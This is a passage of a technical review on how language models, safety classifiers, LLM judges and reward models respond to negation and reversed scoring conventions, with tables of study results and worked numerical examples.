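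The models preferred the right word 92% to 97% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, which is close to guessing. Adding "not" still moved the scores in the right direction on 95% to 98% of the pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which word scored higher.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in the later layers that follow a shortcut. The word "amphibian" often appears near "frog", so these heads promote "frog" whether or not the sentence contains "not". To test this, the researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onward, so that each token could attend only to itself and to the meaningless marker at the start of the text. In those layers, a token could not collect information from the rest of the sentence.

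| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary prompts stayed close to its normal level, so the change did not simply damage the model. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results from the best layer for each model. Even at that layer, about a third of the answers were wrong.

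The components that handle negation correctly are in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama. For "not gas", their output promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promotes "America". Zhou and colleagues call this construction, because the model builds a representation of the negated phrase. They had another language model inspect the ten words that each of these layers promoted or suppressed most. That model found promoted words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original concept in over 30%. They conclude that construction plays a larger part than suppression. The exact rates are less certain, because the inspection covered nine layers, and a loose connection is easier to find among up to 90 promoted words per example.

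Both studies found that models register the negation but don't act on it strongly enough. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a correction that is too weak, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a separate shortcut that overrides the correction. These explanations are compatible, and the heads that keep retrieving "Madrid" in Gemma's failures may be doing the same thing as the heads that keep promoting "frog". Neither study tested models as judges.

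### Training models to handle negation

Yoon and colleagues also designed a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which strengthens the change that negation already causes. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. The training target is

target logits = ordinary logits + β × (negated logits − ordinary logits)

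where β is at least 1. The method increases β until another word beats the original answer by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and 7 and 6.5 on the negated one. Negation cuts Madrid's lead from 4 to 0.5, a change of 3.5. If the method requires Paris to lead by 2, half of Madrid's original lead, this change must be multiplied by a factor β such that 4 − 3.5β = −2, which makes β about 1.71. Multiplying the change in each score by β gives target scores of about 4.9 for "Madrid" and 6.9 for "Paris". A second part of the training penalizes changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions.

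The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions and tested it on the five other benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three other methods: fine-tuning on example answers, unlikelihood training (which makes unwanted answers less probable), and direct preference optimization (DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers). They measured variety as 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category.

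| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Fine-tuning and unlikelihood training changed the answer slightly more often than ALiT, and DPO changed it much more often. But unlikelihood training and DPO often produced answers of the wrong kind, and fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. When the stock answer was also the one to avoid, fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised it to 40.2%, but their figure for the remaining cases, 67.1%, is hard to reconcile with the method's overall rate of 85.0%.

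ALiT hardly affected general ability, with the average score on four benchmarks falling from 78.0 to 77.7. But all the negation questions were open-ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would make a judge answer "Is this correct?" and "Is this incorrect?" more consistently.

### Reading a judgment from the hidden state

Jang and colleagues studied yes-or-no judgments. They distinguish a model's judgment (its internal assessment) from its verdict (the word it produces). In their main experiment, four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from four benchmarks and then said whether their answers were correct.

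Jang and colleagues looked for the judgment in the final layer's hidden state, recorded just before the verdict. They averaged the states for correct answers and the states for incorrect answers, then took the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states. A new state is scored by how far it lies along this direction. They call this scoring rule a readout. They built it using the ordinary question, "Is the proposed answer correct?", and then applied it unchanged to other instructions.

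They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the ranking is backwards. For the model's own verdict, the score is how much more likely the model is to output the word that means "correct" than the word that means "incorrect". An equal lean toward "no" on every item doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC ignores a uniform tendency to reject and captures other failures.

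A simplified example shows a weakness in the readout. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers. The first is +1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if it does not. The second is +1 if the model is about to output "yes" and −1 if "no". On the ordinary question the two numbers always match, so the readout adds them with equal weight.

| Question | Model's judgment | Judgment number | Word number | Readout | Judgment number only |
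|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | correct | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Is it correct? | incorrect | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Is it incorrect? | correct | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Is it incorrect? | incorrect | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

On the negated question, the readout gives both answers a 0, although the model judged and answered correctly every time. Ignoring the word number solves the problem.

### Removing the effect of the instruction

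Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, none of them labeled "judgment" or "word". To find the part to ignore, Jang and colleagues gave the model the same question and proposed answer under two different instructions, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. Only the instruction changed, so the difference reflects the instruction. In the simplified example, the judgment numbers cancel out and only the word numbers remain.

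The researchers repeated this for many inputs and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of data, to identify the directions that recurred. There were typically about eight, and together they form what the researchers call the expression subspace. If w is the readout's direction and the columns of E are the directions of the subspace, the corrected readout is

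w − EEᵀw

This subtracts the part of w that lies inside the subspace. The score from what remains is the isolated judgment.

Finding the subspace does not require knowing which answers are correct, although building the original readout does. For the correctness tasks, Jang and colleagues found the subspace from pairs of prompts with five response formats, such as "Yes/No" and "A/B", and from pairs of ordinary and negated questions from two other tasks. They used the negated correctness question, and the prompts in which "No", "False" or 0 meant correct, only for testing.

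| Instruction | Model's verdict | Original readout | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

The isolated judgment lost little under any of the reversed instructions. Building a new readout for each instruction from its correct answers raised the score only slightly, from 0.803 to 0.810. Using 0 for "correct" did much less damage than using "No" or "False", which suggests that the models associate these words with a negative judgment more firmly than they do the digit.

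The verdict and the original readout have similar averages under negation, but they tend to fail in different cases. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, with a verdict AUROC of 0.853. Its readout scored 0.174 because the model correctly switched its words and the readout depends on those words. Qwen2.5-7B did not switch reliably, so its verdict scored 0.432, while its readout still reached 0.684. The isolated judgment scored 0.829 for the larger model and 0.835 for the smaller one.

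### The safety result

The same four models also judged whether replies from BeaverTails, a collection with human safety labels, were safe. For this task, Jang and colleagues excluded the negated safety question when estimating the subspace.

| Safety instruction | Model's verdict | Original readout | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 |
| Negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 |
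| "No" means safe | 0.793 | 0.522 | 0.885 |
| "False" means safe | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.890 |
| 0 means safe | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.893 |

The paper's most striking result is the rise from 0.480 to 0.891 on the negated question, but both scores come from readouts that the researchers applied to the models' hidden states. The models' stated verdicts scored 0.894 on the ordinary question and 0.782 on the negated one, so the isolated judgment, at 0.891, beat the stated verdict by 0.109. On a third task, judging whether one statement follows from another, negation lowered the stated verdict's score more, from 0.864 to 0.627, while the isolated judgment scored 0.827.

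### Has the assessment changed?

A readout can score high against the benchmark's labels without capturing the model's own assessment. Jang and colleagues therefore built another readout from the model's right-or-wrong verdicts on the ordinary correctness question, removed the expression subspace from it, and applied it to hidden states from the negated question. If negation had changed the assessment, the readout should have matched the model's verdicts on the negated question. It matched the verdicts on the ordinary question much better, with a median AUROC of 0.924 against 0.675.

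The two verdicts contradicted each other on 10% to 78% of inputs, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on those inputs, the readout predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This is the best evidence that much of the inconsistency in these models arises when they report a judgment.

Comparing results across layers supports the same conclusion. Halfway through the network, a readout scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one. Nine-tenths of the way through, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. The isolated judgment hardly differed between the questions at either depth, so the reversed instruction interferes with the readout mainly in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues also found their shortcut heads in the second half of the network, though on a different task.

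Control experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, and neither did removing the directions that best identify which instruction the model received. Removing only the three directions that came from negated questions produced almost all of the improvement. Removing a subspace built only from different response formats raised the score on the negated question to just 0.733, so the method needs some examples of negation, though they can come from another task.

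### Readable information may go unused

Information in a hidden state can predict the right answer without influencing the model's output. Jang and colleagues tested for influence by adding the readout's direction to the hidden state three-quarters of the way through the network. Across the range they tried, this raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points with the "Yes/No" format, while random directions had almost no effect. But they added the original direction, about half of which lies inside the expression subspace, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the part they call the isolated judgment.

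Some of that part may not be a judgment. A readout reached 0.741 before the prompt had asked the model to assess anything, compared with 0.818 just before the verdict. The hidden state could contain signs that a question was difficult, which would help predict errors, or, in the safety task, signs of a violent topic. Such features stay the same when the question is negated, so a readout that relied on them would also look stable. The rise after the judgment question suggests that the model adds something beyond these features, but the paper claims only a separation in the hidden states and leaves open how the model computes its verdict.

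The main results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and further tests extended them to 32 billion. All the judgments were binary, so the experiments can't show whether a judge that changes its scores on a reversed five-point scale has kept the same assessment. The models also answered immediately, with a word or a short sentence. A judge that reasons before it scores might correct the error in writing, or might change its standard, as GPT-5 did in its rationales for opposite questions. Reading a hidden state requires access to the model's internals, which developers have for open-weight judges but not for those they can only query through an API.

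## Safety judges and classifiers

Safety classifiers decide which chatbot replies reach users, so confusion about the direction of the scale can release harmful text or block harmless text. Developers differ on whether a high score means safe or harmful, and a classifier trained on one convention may give wrong answers when the question is reversed. Judges that apply a written policy are more flexible, but their verdicts can depend on how the policy presents its rules.

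### Conflicting conventions

Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian both output "yes" when a text breaks a rule. *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses the question "Does the Chatbot Response violate the above principle?" In *Granite Guardian* (2024), Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues ask the model whether a message is harmful under a given definition. They also describe Meta's Llama Guard, whose output begins with "safe" or "unsafe".

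OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the developer, who also chooses the labels. A code example from UC San Diego uses 1 for a violation and 0 for anything else. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* has the model end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

Numerical scales run in both directions. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), a judge rates two kinds of threat from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings, so high totals mean harm. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 grades replies from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal).

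| System | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Yes | No |
| Granite Guardian | Yes | No |
| Llama Guard | unsafe | safe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | set by the policy, such as 1 or VIOLATION | set by the policy, such as 0 or SAFE |
| CourtGuard | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 (4 is borderline) |
| GPT-5.2 refusal scale | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |

A 5 means "unsafe" in CourtGuard and "safe" on the refusal scale. The refusal scale also uses 0 for an invalid or missing reply. A developer who reverses this scale by subtracting every score from 6 would turn a missing reply into a 6, one point worse than the most harmful reply.

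A criterion's name can also mislead. For the criterion "groundedness", Granite Guardian returns "yes" when a reply makes claims its source document does not support, according to IBM. Software around the model can then reverse the direction again. *GraniteGuardian*, another Mozilla.ai page, documents a program that marks a text as valid when the model returns "no". According to the page, developers should phrase their own criteria as violations. If a developer wrote "the reply is polite" instead, the program would reject every reply that the model judged polite.

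### Asking a trained classifier the opposite

Google's researchers fine-tuned ShieldGemma to output a single word, "Yes" or "No", starting from 10,500 labeled examples. The model had to use the policy definition, which varied between examples. But the question always asked about a violation, so the model could learn to output "Yes" for violations without using the question. If a developer asks whether a reply complies with the policy, the model may answer correctly or may still output "Yes" for violations, and the developer would have to test it on labeled replies to find out which.

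Granite Guardian lets developers write their own criteria, but its predefined criteria all describe faults, and in IBM's examples the model's written reasoning ends with a score of "yes" because there is a risk. If a criterion describes something good, such as "the reply is safe", a "yes" could mean either that the reply meets the criterion or that it is risky. IBM says that custom criteria require testing, and warns against departing from the prescribed template.

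A developer who only needs the opposite convention can convert the score instead. With its two adjustable settings at their neutral values, ShieldGemma's formula is

probability of a violation = p(Yes) ÷ (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) uses the same formula for images. Suppose the bleach reply gets 0.06 for "Yes" and 0.90 for "No". Its probability of a violation is 0.0625, and its probability of being safe is 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375.

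The threshold has to change as well. A rule that blocks replies with a violation score of at least 0.30 becomes one that blocks replies with a safety score of at most 0.70. If the developer converts the score but still blocks scores of 0.30 or more, the system blocks the bleach reply and releases a reply with an 80% chance of being a violation.

This conversion isn't a reversal test, because it uses the same answer twice. It can't show whether the classifier leans toward "yes".

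### Giving a judge a new policy

A developer can give a prompted judge the opposite instruction by changing the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that changing a trained classifier's policy requires retraining, while gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the developer supplies. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* offers a template in which 1 means a violation and 0 means none. A developer could swap the two numbers, or describe permitted text instead of forbidden text. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* warns that the model will not work correctly without a fixed message format called harmony, but that format governs the layout of the messages and leaves the developer free to choose the labels.

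General-purpose models can also judge safety, though not all do it well. Suleymanov and colleagues compared judges on eight safety benchmarks. With an ordinary judging prompt, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 83% accuracy, about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20B (82%) and slightly below WildGuard, a trained classifier (86%). Llama-3-70B reached only 63% with the same kind of prompt.

A model can accept a reversed instruction but apply it inconsistently. When Kim and colleagues renumbered their rubrics, safety was among the most affected capabilities. In Jang and colleagues' models, negating the safety question made the stated verdicts less accurate.

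### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of the policy. The judges assessed AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Each judge read a record of what an agent did and a policy listing six kinds of violation, then answered SAFE or UNSAFE.

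The researchers took 300 records from the benchmark ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges received smaller samples. A language model rewrote the policy in several ways, three of which were meant to preserve its meaning:

- changing the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive
- replacing words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"
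- moving exceptions from within a rule to the front

Three annotators checked whether these rewrites changed each rule's strength, scope or exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict, or the level of risk that counts as unsafe. A rewrite was certified only if all three agreed that none of these had changed. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers replaced the rest until every replacement passed.

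Each judge also ran the original prompt three times at temperature 0. The excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite minus the share that differ between these identical runs.

| Judge | Identical runs that differ | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
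| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The last four columns give excess flips in percentage points. Across the three rewrites combined, the excess is statistically significant for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewrite, but it changed nearly as many when the prompt stayed the same.

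In one case, an agent had republished material from a public-health website. DeepSeek called this safe in all three original runs and after the sentence structure was changed. When synonyms were substituted or the exceptions were moved, it called this unsafe because the agent had not checked the copyright permissions. These changes seem to have affected which rule the judge applied.

Gemini's figure excludes many verdicts that the researchers' program could not read. Counting each one as a change would raise Gemini's excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points. A developer has to decide how to handle a reply whose verdict is unreadable, and treating it as safe or as unsafe can affect the reported rate more than the rewriting does.

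The results also depend on the policy. With a second policy, based on ASSEBench's own categories, GPT-5.4-mini had the largest excess of the four smaller judges (6.1 points) and Claude the smallest (0.5).

### The frontier judge

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study, changed no more verdicts after certified rewrites than on identical runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", with a score of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, because 31% of the verdicts it changed after certified rewrites were on clear cases. A case is clear if human annotators gave it the same label under both a strict and a lenient standard.

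That 31% is weak evidence of a problem, because it doesn't allow for noise. The test of GPT-5.6-sol used the same sample design as those of Claude and DeepSeek, in which 100 of the 150 ASSEBench cases were clear. Three of the five rewrites were certified, so clear cases with certified rewrites made up 40% of all comparisons. If a judge changed its verdicts at random, about 40% of the changes would fall in this group.

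The same share accounts for GPT-5.6-sol's entire deduction. GPT-5.4-mini scored better, at 0.70, but only half of its ASSEBench cases were clear, which lowers the share expected by chance to 30%, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The excess flip rates are better evidence, and they show that GPT-5.6-sol is at least as stable as GPT-5.4-mini.

### Describing safe conduct first

The rewrite closest to a change of polarity describes safe conduct before unsafe conduct. The original rule is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." In the new version, an agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing, and sharing without verification indicates unsafe behavior. SAFE and UNSAFE keep their meanings, so this is only a partial reversal.

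The table shows the excess flips from this rewrite in percentage points. Weng and colleagues also repeated the main test with six identical runs as the baseline and used a third benchmark, ATBench.

| Judge | Main test | Repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
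| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.6 | – | – | – |

All 17 values are positive, but most are small. For the four smaller judges, the values average 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the certified rewrites in the same settings and 4.6 for moved exceptions alone. Putting safe conduct first was therefore about as disruptive as rewording that shouldn't matter. The figures for individual judges are also unstable. Gemini's fell from 9.7 to 1.2 in the repeat, possibly because Google had updated the model between the two runs.

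The direction of the changes affects a reported unsafe rate more than their number does, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini changed only slightly more verdicts than it did between identical runs, but significantly more of the changes went toward SAFE (p = 0.003). DeepSeek and Gemini also leaned toward SAFE, but their p-values of 0.039 and 0.049 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing several judges.

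Weng and colleagues class this rewrite as only near-equivalent because it can change the default verdict, which is the answer a judge should give when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose an agent sends a customer's address to a courier, and the record doesn't show whether it had permission. Two versions of the same rule can lead to different verdicts:

- "Answer UNSAFE if the agent shared data without permission." The judge needs evidence of a violation, finds none and answers SAFE.
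- "Answer SAFE if the agent had permission to share the data." The judge needs evidence of permission, finds none and answers UNSAFE.

Both versions state the same rule but place the burden of proof differently, so a judge that changes its verdict between them may be reading both correctly.

In this example the safe-first version is stricter, whereas Weng and colleagues' judges became more lenient. The judges may have favored the kind of conduct that came first. "Indicates unsafe behavior" is also weaker wording than "must not". The sample rewrite with moved exceptions begins with permitted conduct too, so the order could explain part of its effect, even though the annotators found its default verdict unchanged.

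The burden of proof can also explain why a judge answers "no" to both "Is the reply unsafe?" and "Is the reply safe?" when the reply's safety is unclear. To test polarity alone, an experimenter should state the same default in both prompts, for example that a reply counts as unsafe when the evidence is incomplete.

### From a strict policy to a lenient one

Weng and colleagues also changed the default on purpose. Their strict policy told the judge to answer UNSAFE when in doubt. Their lenient policy told it to lean toward SAFE and required more harm for a violation. Switching from strict to lenient changed 70.5% of DeepSeek's verdicts, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's, 59.0% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 35.0% of Gemini's and 32.0% of Claude's. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from UNSAFE to SAFE.

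The researchers' own figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The switch to a lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no certified rewrite in the main test produced an excess above 10.4 points. GPT-5.6-sol in particular separated the two kinds of change well.

A better reason for concern is that the smaller judges also changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear cases, which human annotators had labeled the same way under both standards. The lenient policy may have been more permissive than the annotators' lenient standard, which would explain some of these changes. But the judges may also have responded to the general tone of the policy instead of checking whether each case was borderline. Either explanation could produce a consistent shift in the expected direction.

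### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how rewording a judge's prompt affects the share of answers it calls harmful. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer with 12 prompts. The judge had to assess either each claim separately or the answer as a whole, with or without an expert persona. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

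All 12 prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful request, but the harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing the wording within a single combination moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%.

GLM-5's harmful rate was 13.8% with a prompt that began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 26.6% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level." Zhang prints these opening instructions in full but only describes the messages that followed, so other differences in wording may have contributed to the gap.

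Most of the variation came from copyright. The harmful rate for requests to reproduce protected text varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rates for chemical and biological weapons and for cybercrime varied by only about 4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it can account for up to 9.9 of the roughly 11.9 points of overall variation, averaged over the six models. The definition of harm may be part of the reason, because song lyrics are not instructions for doing something harmful.

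The ranking of the models was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places under some prompts, but Claude's harmful rate was never more than 1.8 points above GLM-5's.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. Zhang also didn't repeat identical prompts to measure noise, although noise alone would be unlikely to make the same wording the strictest in all four combinations. The judge's output was unreadable in 4.6% of cases. Zhang reports a check that these cases didn't matter, but GLM-5's range is 6.4 points in that check and 18.6 in the main results, so the check seems to use different data.

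None of the 12 prompts reversed the question. But harmful rates varied so much between wordings that a test of reversing the question would need several wordings in each direction.

### What a change of wording does to a reported rate

In a hypothetical example with invented rates, a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 200 are unsafe. One developer asks a judge "Is the reply unsafe?" and flags every "yes". This catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones. Another developer asks the same judge "Is the reply safe?" and flags every "no". This catches 95% of the unsafe replies but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

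| Question | Unsafe replies caught | False alarms | Total flagged | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply unsafe? | 180 | 392 | 572 | 5.72% |
| Is the reply safe? | 190 | 980 | 1,170 | 11.70% |

The true rate is 2%, so both reported rates are far too high, and one is twice the other. Asking whether the reply is safe catches ten more unsafe replies but also raises 588 more false alarms. Only 16% of the replies flagged this way are unsafe, compared with 31% for the other question.

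A false-alarm rate of 10% is plausible on difficult material. Padhi and colleagues report results and sample sizes that imply a rate of about 14% for the larger Granite Guardian model, though their benchmarks include harmless texts chosen because they look harmful.

The judge may be equally good at telling safe replies from unsafe ones under both questions. If its underlying scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, both pairs of rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98. The question then mainly changes the cutoff the judge applies between safe and unsafe. A developer could correct this in a classifier that returns a probability by moving the threshold, but a judge that returns only "yes" or "no" gives the developer no threshold to adjust.

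The developer can instead correct the total, using error rates measured on a labeled sample:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For "Is the reply unsafe?" this gives (5.72 − 4) ÷ (90 − 4) = 2%, and for "Is the reply safe?" it gives (11.70 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10) = 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate for the first question was 4.5% instead of 4%, the estimate would fall to 1.4%.

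Now suppose a second chatbot writes 400 unsafe replies out of 10,000, twice as many as the first. Asked "Is the reply unsafe?", the judge flags 360 unsafe and 384 safe replies, for a reported unsafe rate of 7.44%. If the first chatbot's developer used "Is the reply safe?" and published a rate of 11.70%, the more dangerous chatbot would appear safer.

Using the same question for both chatbots restores the right order here, but understates the difference. The second chatbot's true rate of unsafe replies is twice the first's, but its reported rate is only 1.3 times as high with "Is the reply unsafe?" and 1.15 times as high with "Is the reply safe?". The order can still be wrong if one chatbot's style causes more false alarms. For example, if the first chatbot often explains the dangers of what it refuses to do, its false-alarm rate under "Is the reply safe?" might rise from 10% to 12%. Its reported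 rate would then be 13.66%, higher than the second chatbot's 13.40%.

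## Reward models and rubric-based rewards

When a judge's scores serve as rewards, training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so a mistake about the scale's direction teaches the model to write the replies the developer wanted to prevent. A trained reward model has no written scale to flip, but direction still matters in the preference labels, the user's question, rubric criteria with negative points, and the code.

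### How preference labels set the direction

The usual objective for training a reward model on pairs of replies is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two rewards into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two replies. Training minimizes −log P for the reply labeled "better". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

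Suppose the bleach reply gets 2.7 and a reply that recommends the mixture gets 0.7. The difference is 2, so the model gives the bleach reply an 88% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.13. If the labeler had marked the other reply as better, the same two rewards would give a loss of 2.13, and training would push the rewards in the opposite direction. If a developer swapped every label, training would produce the same reward model with every difference reversed.

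The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective needs correctly ranked pairs but no absolute labels. A negative reward therefore doesn't by itself mean the answer is bad. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave the same one-word answers to ten open reward models, and the average reward ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another.

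If only some labels are wrong, the direction survives but the signal weakens. Let p be the probability that a correct label favors the first reply, and e the share of labels that someone or something has swapped. The first reply then wins with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If one response is preferred over another 88% of the time and a tenth of the labels are swapped, it is marked as preferred only 80% of the time. The difference in reward that best fits the data then shrinks from 2 to about 1.4. The difference disappears when half the labels are swapped and reverses when more than half are.

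### Preference labels from an AI

Some of the labels come from language models, which are again asked a question with a polarity. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method from Anthropic, people still compare replies for helpfulness, but a language model supplies all the labels for harmlessness. It reads a conversation and two replies, (A) and (B), and answers the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The developers then train a preference model on both sets of labels and use it to provide rewards.

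A developer could ask which reply is more harmful and record the answer as the rejected one. The prompt's next sentence would also have to change, because it has the model choose what a wise, ethical and friendly person would more likely say.

The code that stores the answers has to change too. If it still saved the chosen reply as the preferred one, every harmlessness label would be backwards while the helpfulness labels stayed correct. The preference model would then learn to reward helpful and harmful replies, and a test of helpfulness alone might not reveal the problem.

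Even with correct code, the labeling model may answer the two questions inconsistently. Liu and colleagues found that training a judge to pick the better summary did not teach it to pick the worse one. A labeling model that tends to choose (A) because of its position would also make (A) the preferred reply too often when asked for the less harmful reply, and the rejected reply too often when asked for the more harmful one. Random ordering turns this bias into noise. But if (A) always came from an older version of the chatbot, the choice of question would determine which version the reward model favored.

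To measure directly how much the question changes the rewards, researchers would need to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with labels from the "less harmful" question and one with converted labels from the "more harmful" question. Liu and colleagues tested judges, and Christian and colleagues examined finished reward models, so neither study made this comparison.

### Asking for the best or the worst thing ever

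Christian and colleagues reversed the question put to reward models. They tested ten models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the leaderboard of RewardBench, the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues renumbered the scales of prompted judges. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. This gave about 128,000 replies for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

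The highest-scoring words differed greatly between models. A 2-billion-parameter model gave some of its highest rewards to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The smaller model's lowest rewards went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the larger model's went mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

Asking for the "best" thing ever produced nearly the same ranking as asking for the "greatest". When the question was changed to the "worst" thing ever, negative words received the higher rewards, so the models did respond to the reversal.

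They also measured how steeply the reward changed with a word's emotional value, using two expert-made word lists common in psychology. When they prompted for the best thing, the reward changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When they prompted for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who pay more attention to good features when a question is positive and to bad ones when it is negative.

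The two sets of rewards formed a funnel shape when plotted against each other. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, some scored well on one, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own). The researchers conclude that reward models do not treat "best" as simply the inverse of "worst".

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't reveal a mistake. A piece of code is a bad answer whether the question asks for the best thing ever or the worst, so even a perfect reward model would produce a funnel. The difference in slopes could be reasonable too. "Murder" and "traffic" are both wrong answers to a question about the best thing ever, so there is little reason for a reward model to score them differently unless the question asks for the worst.

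Word frequency provides clearer evidence of a problem, because how common a word is should hardly matter to either answer. After the researchers controlled for emotional value, more common words earned significantly higher rewards in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". Word frequency therefore seems to affect rewards more when the question is negative, though this evidence comes from only three prompts and single-token answers.

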